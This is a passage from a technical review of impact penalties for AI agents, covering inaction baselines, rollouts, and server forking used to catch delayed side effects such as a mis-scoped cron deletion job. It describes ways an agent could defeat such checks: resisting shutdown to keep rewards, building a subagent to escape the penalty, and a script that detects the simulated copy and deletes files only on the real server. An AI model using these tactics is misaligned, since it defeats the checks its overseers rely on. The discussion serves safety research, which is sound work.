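The third objection is that an agent that keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to prevent shutdown, because shutdown would end those rewards. At 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the future rewards are worth 100 points, twice the reward for the whole trip to the store in the earlier calculation. A measure that counts all changes would penalize the agent for evading shutdown, but the penalty would have to outweigh these additional rewards, and the published off-switch experiments included no such rewards.

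Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and suggest separating its two kinds with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For a task with a goal state, the task's consequences are the nodes that the goal state's arrows lead to. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those nodes and allow offsetting everywhere else. In the vase room, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase intact", so the agent must leave the vase alone. On the trip to the store, the open door is a cause of the agent's arrival. The broken vase follows from the open door, not the arrival, so the agent may close the door.

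This gives the right answer in both examples, and it doesn't reward the agent for staying switched on. But it requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings, which a person would have to draw or the agent would have to learn. Lindner and colleagues propose it as a research direction without testing it, and they say extending it to tasks without a goal state is still an open problem.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs an attainable utility penalty whenever its distance from a red button changes. It can walk straight to the blue button in 8 steps or take a 46-step detour with a smaller penalty. If it can temporarily block its own ability to move towards the red button, it may do better than on either route by incurring one penalty for the block and then walking straight to the blue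 button. The robot wasn't trying to reach the red button, so the block only reduces the measured change in its abilities. In the post, this happens with the starting state, initial inaction and stepwise baselines, so the criticism applies to both sides of the dispute. A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the behaviour to the deviation measure, which measures what the agent could achieve if it acted as well as possible. Changing the baseline therefore wouldn't remove it.

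### The future-task experiments

The paper by Krakovna and colleagues that contains the wind and the vase recommends the initial baseline over the stepwise one, and builds a method on it. The method rewards the agent for preserving its ability to carry out some other task afterwards. At step $T$, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\big]$$

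Each future task $i$ is to reach one particular state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from state $s$, and $s'_T$ is the state that $T$ noops from the start would have produced. Because of the maximum, the agent gets full credit for a future task if it could finish the task at least as quickly as an agent that had done nothing so far. It gains nothing by being quicker, so it has no reason to take the sushi from the customer. In a deterministic world, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

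The factor $D(s_T)$ is 1 in the final state of the episode and $1-\gamma$ in every earlier state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final state counts a hundred times as much as any earlier one. An agent that makes a mess and clears it up before the end therefore loses very little.

The experiments compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The test worlds were the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase on the shortest path, the box room, and puzzles in which two or three boxes stand between the agent and some coins. With no extra reward, the agent caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box rooms and two or three in the puzzles. Rewarding the ability to return to the start helped only in the vase room. The exact version of the future-task reward avoided every side effect and left the sushi alone, but it ran out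 of memory on the three-box puzzle. A version with a small neural network ran on that puzzle and reduced the side effects from three to about one per episode.

These results support preserving future tasks. They don't address the door example, since none of the test worlds contains a delayed harm. The case against that baseline rests on a six-state diagram that anyone can check by hand. The experiments don't show how often real tasks have this structure.

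The diagram also makes the initial baseline look better than it is, because the vase breaks before the agent reaches the store and the damage is already there at the final comparison. If the wind were slower, the vase would still be intact at that point, and an agent on a future task could hurry home and close the door. The future-task method doesn't run the final state forward, so it would find little or nothing wrong. In that case, the initial baseline needs a rollout as much as the stepwise one does.

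### The firewall port

The same structure appears when a software agent makes a temporary change. The following case applies the theory to such an agent, but Krakovna, Lindner and their colleagues did not test anything like it.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to test whether a new web service answers requests from outside the network. The firewall blocks the service's port. The agent opens the port, confirms that the service responds correctly and reports that it works, but never closes the port. Three weeks later, an automated internet scan finds an unfinished service that was never meant to be public.

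Suppose too that the agent framework runs an inaction rollout at each tool call and warns a human reviewer about large differences. When the agent asks to open the port, the rollout shows the port staying open indefinitely, and the reviewer gets a warning. The test requires the port, so the reviewer approves. From then on, every baseline includes the open port, so later tool calls that leave it open don't trigger a warning about it. If the agent forgets to close the port, the framework has no tool call to check for that mistake. If the agent does close it, a measure that counts all changes produces a second warning.

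The result depends on how much the agent does in a single step. If one script opens the port, runs the test and closes the port, the script counts as one tool call with almost no lasting effect. The rollout also favours opening the port with a timer that closes it, because the port closes again in the simulated future. The stepwise check therefore encourages the agent to arrange the undoing in the same call as the action, but this doesn't help when the agent can't know in advance how long it will need the port.

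A check at the end of the task handles this better. It runs the server forward from the state the agent found and from the state the agent left, with the agent doing nothing in both runs, and compares the results. If the task took 40 minutes and the horizon is a day, the run from the starting state has to last a day and 40 minutes so that both end at the same time. The two runs differ in whether the port is open, and the check can find this without predicting the scan from the internet. If the agent had closed the port in time, the runs would not differ on this point. A later section covers how to make and run such copies of a real system.

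Vika mentions a similar option for a different reason. The initial inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed since the start, which complicates standard learning methods. One option Vika suggests is computing a single penalty by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole behaviour with a rollout of inaction. Vika notes that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only needs to predict what follows from a noop. A check after the task avoids that requirement because the agent has already acted and only the noops remain to simulate.

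Checking at the end also weakens two objections to the initial baseline. If the company judges the result and the side effects in the same final state, the agent can't collect its reward first and undo the work afterwards. For example, if the task had been to make the service public, closing the port would fail the task. Since no reward arrives after the check, the agent also has no later reward to protect by staying switched on. The objection about tasks without a finished state still applies to an agent that looks after a server for months.

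The end-of-task check comes too late for anything that can't be undone. If the agent deleted the only copy of a database halfway through, the check would report the loss, but only a rollout before the tool call could have prevented it. The check can also miss a harm completely. An intruder may come in while the port is open for the test, copy some files and leave no trace on the server. The port is closed by the end, so the two futures match and the check finds nothing.

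## The jump, the winding road and the helper: what counts as doing nothing

Every rollout so far has assumed that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. The behaviour a rollout assumes of the agent is called the rollout policy. Inaction is a reasonable policy for a vase on a belt, which falls whether or not the agent is around. But many ordinary actions are harmless only because of what the agent does next.

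### A jump without a landing

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout after take-off, the agent can't act, so it can't prepare to land. Suppose a robot carrying a vase jumps over a ditch and has to bend its legs one step later to land softly. If it does nothing in the air, it lands stiffly and the vase breaks. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V = 1$ while the robot could still end up with an intact vase, the rollout value is 0.1 just after take-off and 1 on the bank. The robot therefore gets a penalty of 0.9 for taking off, even if it always lands softly.

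At the next step, the stepwise baseline has the robot do nothing in mid-air, which breaks the vase. A soft landing then adds 0 to the penalty if only losses count and 1 if all changes count. These values are the same as for the open door, but the problem there was that the agent had no reason to close the door after opening it, whereas here the robot may refuse a jump that it would have completed safely.

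Lindner and colleagues suggest that future work should replace inaction with another rollout policy, such as the agent's current policy, but only in the branch that starts with the agent's action. The baseline must keep inaction because if both branches followed the agent's policy, an agent about to put a vase on a belt would put it there one step later in the baseline, and the two futures would hardly differ. Attainable utility without rollouts failed to protect the off-switch for much the same reason.

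The table gives the total penalty for the jump, calculated from the rollout formula. Lindner and colleagues did not test their suggestion.

| | Inaction rollout, losses only | Inaction rollout, all changes | Policy rollout, losses only | Policy rollout, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and land softly | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Jump and break the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If only losses count, using the agent's own policy for the rollouts gives the right answer. If all changes count, landing softly is still slightly worse than breaking the vase, because a new rollout policy doesn't change the baseline at the second step, which is still a robot doing nothing in the air.

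The policy rollout also counts intended effects more than once. The robot from the first section earns 50 points for an omelette and incurs a penalty of 10 for breaking the eggs. Suppose it breaks them on the tenth step. From the first step to the tenth, following its policy would lead to broken eggs and inaction would leave them whole, so it incurs a penalty at each step, rising from 3.9 to 10. The total is about 65, more than the omelette earns, so the robot doesn't make it. With an inaction rollout, it would incur the 10-point penalty only once. The designer could weaken the whole penalty to compensate, but the right amount depends on how many steps ahead the agent plans each effect.

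### Partial and complete models

A policy rollout also requires the complete environment model that Vika mentioned, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a partial model that predicts what follows a noop. An agent can learn this partial model by taking noops and observing what happens. In the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent sample from its own experience of the noop. In states where it had never tried the noop, the agent assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model of the noop.

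That is encouraging, but the assumption about untried states would be a serious weakness when harm is delayed. An agent that has never stood idle after putting a vase on a belt would predict that the vase stays where it is, so the rollout would miss any later harm. The agents in these experiments had at least 50,000 episodes to explore tiny worlds. A coding agent on a company's server usually has one attempt and has never waited there until two in the morning.

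On a server, though, the framework can copy the machine and let the copy run, as a later section describes, so it may not need to predict what follows from a noop. A policy rollout would also require running the language model inside the copy. If a task takes 40 tool calls and the framework plays out the rest of the task after each one, the copies must execute 780 additional calls. The model's choices are also usually partly random, so it may avoid causing harm in the copy but still cause it on the real server.

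### Planning for a window

The proposal in *Low impact agency* to compare a plan $\pi$ for a window of $\tau$ steps with $\tau$ noops lies between the two rollout policies. The penalty is

$$d\big(s^{\pi}_{t+\tau};\; I^{\tau}(s_t)\big)$$

A window of two steps is enough for the jump. The robot takes off and lands within the window, so the vase is intact in both futures and neither half of the jump incurs a penalty. The broken eggs count once if the whole task fits into one window.

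*Low impact agency* points out that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline that restarts every $\tau$ steps, so offsetting returns within each window. The agent may put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also has a reason to close the front door behind it. According to the review, the compromise may be worth having for this reason.

The method can still miss effects that occur after the window ends. With $\tau = 20$, an agent can put a vase on a long belt at step 19. The vase is still intact and within reach when the states are compared, and the next window starts with it already on the belt. Running both final states forward with noops would catch this. But if a window closed while the robot was in mid-air, the noops would also bring back the penalty for a safe jump. The method therefore works best when windows end where the agent could safely stop.

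### The winding road

In the jump, inaction becomes dangerous only after the agent has taken off. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. They point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have wrecked the car.

Suppose the road bends at every step, and the agent can either turn gently or turn sharply and spill coffee over the seats. In the baseline, the agent doesn't turn, the car crashes and the seats are ruined. If only losses count, neither turn incurs a penalty, so the agent has no reason to protect the seats. If all changes count, the penalty favors the sharp turn. After a gentle turn, the seats stay clean for one more step before the car crashes in the rollout, which gives a penalty of 0.1 for the seats. After a sharp turn, the seats are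 ruined in both futures, so the penalty for them is zero.

Keeping the car on the road also changes the future, so each bend adds another 0.1 to the penalty. This rises to 0.65 per bend if the bends are further apart and each turn of the wheel keeps the car safe for ten steps. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Vika called these repeated penalties a general problem with inaction rollouts that needs fixing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper on the benchmark with the green patterns, warns that the stepwise baseline may predispose agents to inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

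Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and inaction on a highway is not safe. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because an agent should not have to answer for outcomes it didn't cause. Their view seems right for the sushi restaurant, where the customer was always going to eat the dish. It is much less convincing for a moving car. Once the agent is driving, everyone in the car relies on it to steer, so a crash that follows from letting go of the wheel is hardly an outside event.

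Moving the baseline back to the start of the drive helps if the car was parked then. Lindner and colleagues note that it doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, because the car is already moving in the starting state.

A better default would be to keep following the road. If both branches do that, the seats stay clean in the baseline, a gentle turn incurs no penalty and a sharp one incurs the full 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this default but say it is hard to define one independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each environment, which takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem open and think researchers must solve it before impact penalties can be used for tasks that require continuous control.

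Software agents can have such tasks too. Suppose an overloaded web service would fail unless an agent adjusted its settings every minute. If the agent chooses a setting that drops one customer request in ten, that looks like an improvement over inaction, even if another setting would have dropped none. A company may have a better default than inaction, such as handing the service to the engineer on call. The rollout would then need a prediction of what the engineer would do, so the partial model would no longer be enough.

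### The helper

An agent can also build another agent, which Armstrong calls a subagent, and then stop acting while the subagent works. Armstrong argues that building a subagent can defeat an impact penalty. The stepwise baseline never penalizes a noop, so an agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing forever can incur a penalty only for the steps up to the subagent's creation.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld in which a robot earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button. It incurs an attainable utility penalty if it changes how quickly it could get a red button pressed. The robot assembles a second robot from parts nearby and programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely. Without a rollout, the penalty for this is zero, because the first robot could still walk to the red button as fast as before and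 the comparison ends before the second robot starts moving.

A rollout would include that moment, but in *(In)action rollouts* Armstrong argues that the subagent can get around this too. With attainable utility, a rollout measures how well the agent would do at an auxiliary goal if it waited for a number of steps and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent can program the subagent so that, if the agent does this, the subagent must help or hinder it just enough that it does as well as it would have done alone. Otherwise, the subagent may do almost anything. All the measured values then stay equal in the rollouts, but the agent never actually pursues the auxiliary goals, so the condition never applies.

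Vika doubted that a subagent could keep the values equal for every goal and every waiting time unless it did nothing. Armstrong answered that this depends on how early the subagent can tell what the agent is doing. If it has to wait to find out, it must meanwhile keep the power to influence many goals at once. The agent could help by sending a signal, such as an action with a tiny effect instead of the noop, to tell the subagent that it isn't in one of the imagined futures.

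The signal looks like the weakest part of the argument, because sending it is an action with its own rollout. The subagent is loose in the future after the signal but still restrained in the baseline, so the agent may incur the penalty when it sends the signal. A commenter raised this objection to an earlier version of the illustrated post, in which the robot signalled by spinning, and Armstrong corrected the post. According to the corrected version, the subagent is never completely free if the rollout policy is inaction or the agent's actual policy. In both cases the agent behaves in reality just as it does in the rollout, so the subagent cannot tell the two apart. This is a reason to keep inaction as the rollout policy, despite the jump.

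Even then, the penalty is weaker, because it restricts what the subagent actually does rather than what the agent could do. Armstrong compares the result to an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. The robot incurs a penalty for walking close to the red button, since it could press the button sooner from there. The subagent can walk straight past the button without penalty as long as it doesn't press it. In an earlier example of Armstrong's, the penalty is meant to stop the agent from gaining the ability to teleport, but the subagent can gain that ability without penalty.

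Vika replied that a subagent escapes the penalty only if it achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and that the designer can choose goals which any subagent is bound to achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If the agent did nothing, it would stay in that state, but a subagent would change something sooner or later. Armstrong objected that the penalty for building a subagent also has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task in some other way. Building one might still be the lowest-penalty way to get anything done, because the agent incurs no further penalty afterwards and the subagent can control its effects very finely.

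Armstrong's doubt about the size of the penalty seems justified for this goal. Even without a subagent, the agent could leave the earlier state in one step, so its attainable value for the goal is already close to the maximum, and building a subagent can raise it only slightly. Vika also acknowledged that the winding road gives the agent a clear incentive to build a subagent. The agent could build one to drive, let go of the wheel and stop incurring a penalty at every bend.

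*Low impact agency* summarizes which penalties are vulnerable to subagents. A subagent can get around a limit on how much power the agent gains, but only if the agent doesn't control it, because otherwise the subagent's abilities would count as the agent's own. It can't get around a penalty for losing abilities in the same way. It also doesn't help against measures that describe the world without reference to the agent, such as a long list of facts like the air pressure in Dhaka. Comparing the files on two simulated servers is one such measure, so it detects a file deleted within the horizon whether the agent or a subagent deleted it.

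Armstrong treats the subagent as the clearest example of a wider problem, time inconsistency, in which an agent will accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. The robot in the previous section did this without a helper when it blocked its own way to the red button, lowering its penalties by giving up an option it never meant to use. A software agent might hand its database password to a script and delete its own copy. It would incur one penalty for the access it gave up. After that, its own ability to change the database would stay at zero, so a measure based on that ability would not respond to anything the script did. Because the script would still have the access, this differs from simply giving up unneeded access, which security teams usually like agents to do.

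### Two readings of inaction on a server

Gridworlds come with a noop action, but on a server someone has to define what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues equate the noop with switching the agent off, and say that this is not straightforward to represent as a policy in environments without a given noop. For a language-model agent, doing nothing could mean making no further tool calls while everything it has started keeps running. It could also mean that the processes it started and the jobs it scheduled all stop too.

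The two readings give very different rollouts for some of the earlier cases:

| What the agent has done | No further tool calls | Everything it started halts |
|---|---|---|
| Started Ash's two scripts | They keep using resources | They are gone |
| Scheduled the clean-up job | The uploads disappear at 2 a.m. | The job is gone and the uploads are safe |
| Opened the firewall port | The port stays open | The port stays open |
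| Restarted the company's database | The database keeps working | The database stops |

Halting everything removes the scripts and the scheduled job from the rollout, and these are the delayed effects the rollout was meant to find. The open port survives because it is a setting, not a process. Halting can also produce false alarms. If the agent restarted the company's database as part of a repair, the database is now a process the agent started, so halting it makes the rollout show an outage that will not happen.

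The first reading is the better starting point for the rollout, which has to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, even though somebody switching off a misbehaving agent may well want everything it started to stop too. It still has to be adjusted for the agent's framework. Claude Code stops its background commands when it exits, so a rollout that lets them run all night would be wrong if the session closes at five.

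The scheduled prompts of Claude Code and Codex are harder to classify, because they start the language model again. A rollout that forbids all tool calls would leave out everything the scheduled run does. It is better to treat that run as a helper, which is part of the world the agent leaves behind and should be allowed to act in the rollout. Simulating it means running the language model in the copy, so even an inaction rollout can require predicting the agent's later behaviour.

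A helper on a server might also be able to tell the copy from the original. A script could check whether it can reach the internet and delete files only if it can. If the framework cuts the copy off from the network, the script will delete files on the real server but not in the copy. Network access then provides the signal that Armstrong's subagent needed, without any further action by the agent.

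### A half-finished migration

A software task resembles the jump when it passes through a broken state on the way to a working one. Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as one piece of text, and the company asks an agent to split it into street, city and postcode. The agent changes the database with one tool call and, 20 seconds later, installs a new version of the shop's software with the next. During those 20 seconds, the old software can't read the new addresses, and orders fail.

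After the first call, an inaction rollout with a one-day horizon shows a day of failed orders, although the real interruption would last 20 seconds. If the framework warns a human reviewer about large differences, the reviewer gets an alarming report about a reasonable plan. The second call also produces a large warning if the measure counts all changes, because the shop stays broken in the baseline and works after the call. If the reviewer approves the first call but refuses the second because of this warning, the shop stays broken.

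A rollout of the whole plan would show the 20 seconds, but it would leave out the possibility that the agent never makes the second call. Agent runs can end early, for instance when they reach their time limit. Suppose one run in a hundred stops between the two calls, and somebody takes two hours to notice and repair the shop. These failures would add an average of 72 seconds of interruption per run, more than three times the 20 seconds that the plan itself causes. The reviewer would be better informed by seeing both futures and an estimate of how likely the agent is to stop halfway.

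A safer way to do the migration is to add the new address fields while keeping the old one, then install software that works with both, and delete the old field only after everything has moved over. The shop keeps working if the agent stops after any of these calls. An inaction rollout therefore favours this plan over the one with the broken state in the middle, and its pessimistic assumption that the agent won't take the next step is useful here.

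The agent could instead open a database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and keep it open across several tool calls. If inaction means that the agent makes no further calls, and the connection stays open, the unfinished transaction can lock the address table and make new orders wait. If inaction means that every process the agent started halts, the connection closes, the database undoes the changes and the shop carries on as before. To predict which of these will happen, the framework has to account for how long an idle connection would stay open.

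## The scheduled job: copying a machine and running it forward without the agent

An agent framework can look for a tool call's delayed effects by copying the server and letting the copy run without the agent. For example, in a version of the clean-up job from the first section, a company that runs an online shop asks an agent to free up disk space. At 14:00, the agent adds a job that runs at 02:00 every night and deletes files more than 30 days old. The path should be `/srv/shop/tmp`, but the agent writes `/srv/shop`, which also contains customers' uploads.

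### The procedure

The closest practical version of an inaction rollout has seven steps:

1. Before the tool call reaches the real server, the framework pauses the server briefly and takes a snapshot of its disk and memory.
2. It starts two forks from the snapshot.
3. It executes the tool call in one fork only, so only that fork's schedule contains the new job.
4. It detaches the agent from both forks. No further tool calls reach them, but everything already running or scheduled continues.
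5. It cuts both forks off from the outside network, so that they can't send real emails or change data elsewhere. (A later section covers services that nobody can copy.)
6. It moves both clocks forward to just before 02:00, lets the job run and stops at 02:15.
7. It compares the two disks.

In the fork with the job, the old temporary files are gone, as the company wanted, but so are the old uploads. The other fork still has both. The framework can now warn a human reviewer about the uploads while they still exist on the real server.

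The fork without the job is the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues used a single comparison, which here means comparing the disks at 02:15, a horizon of twelve and a quarter hours.

The rollout needs no calls to the language model. The model has already chosen the tool call, and inaction means it makes no further choices. From 14:00 on, both forks run only ordinary software, such as the scheduler, a shell and the command that deletes the files. The exception is a scheduled prompt, which starts the model again.

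*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a kind of rollout that takes more compute. Each candidate action runs in its own copy of a virtual machine, and the agent then continues acting in that copy, up to a fixed number of steps. A judge receives the later actions and screenshots along with the candidate. With four candidates and five further steps each, the model would have to choose up to 20 more actions.

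### Copying files, processes and databases

A virtual machine is the easiest kind of machine to copy whole, because the software that runs it already has access to its disk and memory. The copy includes the scheduler, every running program and the machine's clock. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, each branch gets a full copy of the disk and memory images, which takes a lot of space. Copy-on-write storage, which file systems such as ZFS and Btrfs use, avoids most of this. The forks share their data with the original, and the system copies a block only when one of them changes it. Two forks that differ by one line in a schedule therefore take up little more space than one.

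Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's operating-system kernel. But copying a container's files does not copy its running programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that two well-known coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, work in Docker containers, where forking means stopping the container, saving its files and starting it again, which loses whatever was in memory.

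Restarting the container in the fork may do no harm if the job is in a schedule file, since the scheduler rereads the file when it restarts. But the agent could also have started a script that sleeps for twelve hours and then deletes the files. That script exists only as a running process, so the restart ends it and the rollout shows no deletion.

To keep such a script, the framework has to save processes too. On Linux it can use CRIU, a tool that writes a group of processes to disk with their memory, open files and connections. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, argue that the two kinds of state must also come from the same moment. If only the files go back to an earlier state, a running program still remembers file contents that no longer exist. Their table of existing methods shows how long saving and restoring take:

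| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms | No | Yes |
| E2B sandbox | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. For files, it freezes the current writable layer and puts a new one on top. For processes, it keeps a frozen copy in memory and makes new copies from that. In the agent runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, each step changed an average of 12.2 per cent of process memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files.

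The fastest method, however, is a poor choice for the clean-up job. DeltaBox's branches run inside one virtual machine and share its kernel and all files outside the task's code repository. If the uploads are outside the repository, the job in one branch also deletes them for the other, and the comparison shows no difference. Copying the full virtual machine takes a second or two longer but keeps the two futures completely separate.

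If the shop's database runs on the same machine, copying the machine copies the database too. If it runs elsewhere, each fork needs its own branch of the database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names two products that offer this: Neon, which makes copy-on-write branches of PostgreSQL databases, and Dolt, which lets users branch and merge a database much as programmers do with code in Git.

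### Moving the clock

Without a faster clock, the forks would reach 02:00 at the same moment as the real server, too late to prevent anything. In a virtual machine, the framework can set the machine's own clock. A container uses its host's clock for the time of day, so the framework has to change the time each program receives. The library libfaketime does this by intercepting the standard time calls. It works for programs that load their libraries when they start, but a program with its libraries built in never loads libfaketime and still gets the real time.

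The framework has to set the clock to shortly before 02:00 and let it pass the hour at normal speed before checking the disk. Jumping straight to 02:15 can skip the job. Debian's version of cron, for example, treats a forward jump of more than three hours as a correction to the clock and doesn't run the jobs in between.

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment from Apple for agents that learn over days or weeks. Its simulated clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy, then jumps to the next scheduled event once nothing is busy. In one run, the agent finished its last task of the day, and the clock jumped 15.6 hours in one real second to a memory clean-up due at 02:00. It then ran at normal speed during the clean-up.

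A benchmark that covers 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours over 100 runs. In a slower run that Jung and colleagues traced in detail, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 days in 22 real seconds. The agent's working sessions took up nearly all of the remaining 11 hours, and an inaction rollout has no such sessions. The timing was also accurate in a second benchmark, where all 13,050 simulated events occurred and 98.7 per cent of those the researchers could check came after the specified delay.

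SCLATE has one timeline, with no fork in which the action never happened, and it isn't designed to find side effects. It gets its events from adapters written for each benchmark and agent. On the shop's server, the framework would have to collect events from the schedule files, the job queues and the timers inside running programs. If it misses an event, the clock may jump past that event.

### Steps of ten seconds and steps from event to event

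The discounted rollout formula gives each step less weight than the one before, but a server has no natural step. If a step lasts ten seconds, 02:00 is 4,320 steps away from 14:00. The agent could remove the job at any time before then, so the penalty for losing the uploads is multiplied by $\gamma^{4320}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$,

$$0.99^{4320} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-19}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. The result also depends on the arbitrary length of a step. With one-minute steps the factor is about 0.0007, and with one-hour steps it is 0.89, although the job and the damage are the same.

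A larger $\gamma$ would help, but it must be about 0.99984 for the penalty to keep half its size after 4,320 steps. The rollout then has to cover almost 52 hours to include 95 per cent of the total weight.

Jumping from event to event makes the rollout much shorter. Suppose the server rotates its logs at half past every hour and makes a backup at 01:00. The deletion is then the 14th event after 14:00, and $0.99^{14}$ is about 0.87.

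Discounting per event is still a mistake. If the server also had a monitoring job that ran every minute, the deletion would be the 734th event and the factor would fall to about 0.0006. An agent could also shrink its own penalty by adding a harmless timer that goes off every second. It is better to use events to determine where the simulation stops and to base the weights on elapsed time. If the weight halves every week, a loss after twelve hours keeps 95 per cent of its weight however many events come before it. The procedure above avoids the problem by using a fixed horizon and no discount.

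The rollout also has to be quick enough to be useful. Suppose that each of the 14 events takes a minute at normal speed, because cron checks its schedule once a minute, and that the backup takes another 20 minutes, so the rollout finishes after 34 minutes. The agent doesn't have to wait for it, because the new job does nothing during that time. The framework can add the job to the real server at 14:00 and remove it at 14:34 if the comparison shows a problem. A tool call that also does immediate damage would have to wait for the result.

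### Where a false clock fails

Researchers who simulate agents can avoid many timing problems by writing their software for the simulator. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) requires that agent code get its time, delays and random numbers from the simulated environment. The code must not read the system clock or call a sleep function, though ordinary server software does both.

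Expired credentials are one source of error. Suppose the old files are in cloud storage, and the job needs an access token that is valid for an hour. The real server renews the token throughout the evening. The forks can't reach the service that issues tokens, so the token has expired by the time their clocks show 02:00. The job fails to log in and deletes nothing in either fork. The two futures match, so the framework wrongly reports that the job is harmless.

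Allowing the forks to reach the token service wouldn't necessarily solve this, because remote servers keep real time. Many services reject a signed request if its timestamp is more than a few minutes away from their own clock, and a request from the fork would be stamped twelve hours ahead. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a test environment that slows down small games for AI agents, avoids such conflicts by scaling every clock together, including the game server's. It can do this because the same evaluation system controls both sides, whereas a company can't control its cloud provider's clocks.

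Some work also takes real time. A framework might run the clock at 60 times its normal speed instead of jumping, but the processor and the disk don't get faster. The backup that starts at 01:00 still needs 20 real minutes, or 20 hours on the accelerated clock. The deletion would begin one real minute into the backup, whereas on the real server the backup finishes 40 minutes before the deletion starts. The copy might therefore produce an incomplete backup that the real server never would. A clock like SCLATE's keeps the right order because it returns to normal speed while the backup runs.

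That rule doesn't help with a process that is always busy. Suppose the agent leaves a program running that writes 100 MB of logs per minute to a disk with 60 GB free. The disk will be full in ten hours, at midnight. The program never pauses, so the clock never jumps, and the fork's disk fills no sooner than the real server's. The framework can instead run both forks for ten minutes, measure a difference of 1 GB, and extrapolate. The estimate is right as long as the program keeps writing at the same rate.

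A process that mostly sleeps is much easier to simulate. If one of Ash's scripts checked its file every ten seconds, it would wake 4,320 times before 02:00. If each check took a tenth of a second, a simulation that skipped the pauses could run them all in about seven minutes.

### Listing what is pending

The framework can use far fewer resources by listing everything pending before and after the tool call and comparing the lists. It reads the schedule files, system timers, job queues and running processes, which takes about a second and needs no copy of the machine. For the clean-up job, the only difference is a new line that schedules old files under `/srv/shop` for deletion at 02:00.

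The comparison shows the job but not what it will do. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to notice that the path is one level too high and know that customers' uploads are there. The rollout produces a list of the missing uploads, which is much harder to overlook.

The lists can also be identical when the danger is real. Suppose the server already has a nightly clean-up job that runs a script, and the agent changes the path inside the script. The schedule contains the same line before and after, but the next run deletes the uploads. The table compares the two methods for several ways of causing the same loss:

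| What the agent does | Comparing the lists | Running two forks past 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a job with too broad a path | Shows the new job but not the lost files | Shows the lost files |
| Starts a script that sleeps and then deletes | Shows a new process | Shows the lost files if the forks include running processes |
| Changes a script that an existing job runs | Shows nothing | Shows the lost files |
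| Puts a delayed task in the shop's own database | Shows it only if the list covers that database table | Shows the lost files |
| Creates a job in a cloud provider's scheduler | Shows it only if the list covers the provider | Shows nothing unless the framework also simulates the provider |

In the last row, the simpler method can do better, because reading a provider's list of jobs is easier than copying the provider's systems.

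The two methods also work well together. The list supplies the times when the clock has to stop and suggests a horizon, such as the next run of every recurring job. A new entry is a good reason to start a rollout, but a framework shouldn't skip one just because the list is unchanged. It can more safely skip rollouts for tool calls that only read. Dong and colleagues use a rule that could work here. They count a call as read-only if every command in it belongs to a fixed set, which includes `cat` and `grep`, and none of them writes to a file. In one typical agent run, 77 per cent of the checkpoints followed read-only steps.

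### Research on forking and rollback for agents

Several research groups have recently developed ways for agents to copy or restore their working environment with little overhead. Most of the groups want an agent to be able to try something, check whether it worked and go back if it didn't. The check comes soon after the action, so it would miss any effect on a job that doesn't run until 02:00.

In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) let an agent try several solutions in parallel branches. The first branch to succeed, for instance by passing its tests, commits its changes to the original workspace, and the others become invalid. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the workspace held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

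These measurements cover only the file system. The other half of the design, which Wang and Zheng had not yet built, is a new Linux system call that would fork processes and end all of a branch's processes when the branch closes. Even the complete design could leave the clean-up job in place. If the workspace is a project folder, discarding the branch wouldn't remove the job from the system's schedule, which is stored outside that folder. The scheduler would also keep running, because it isn't one of the branch's processes.

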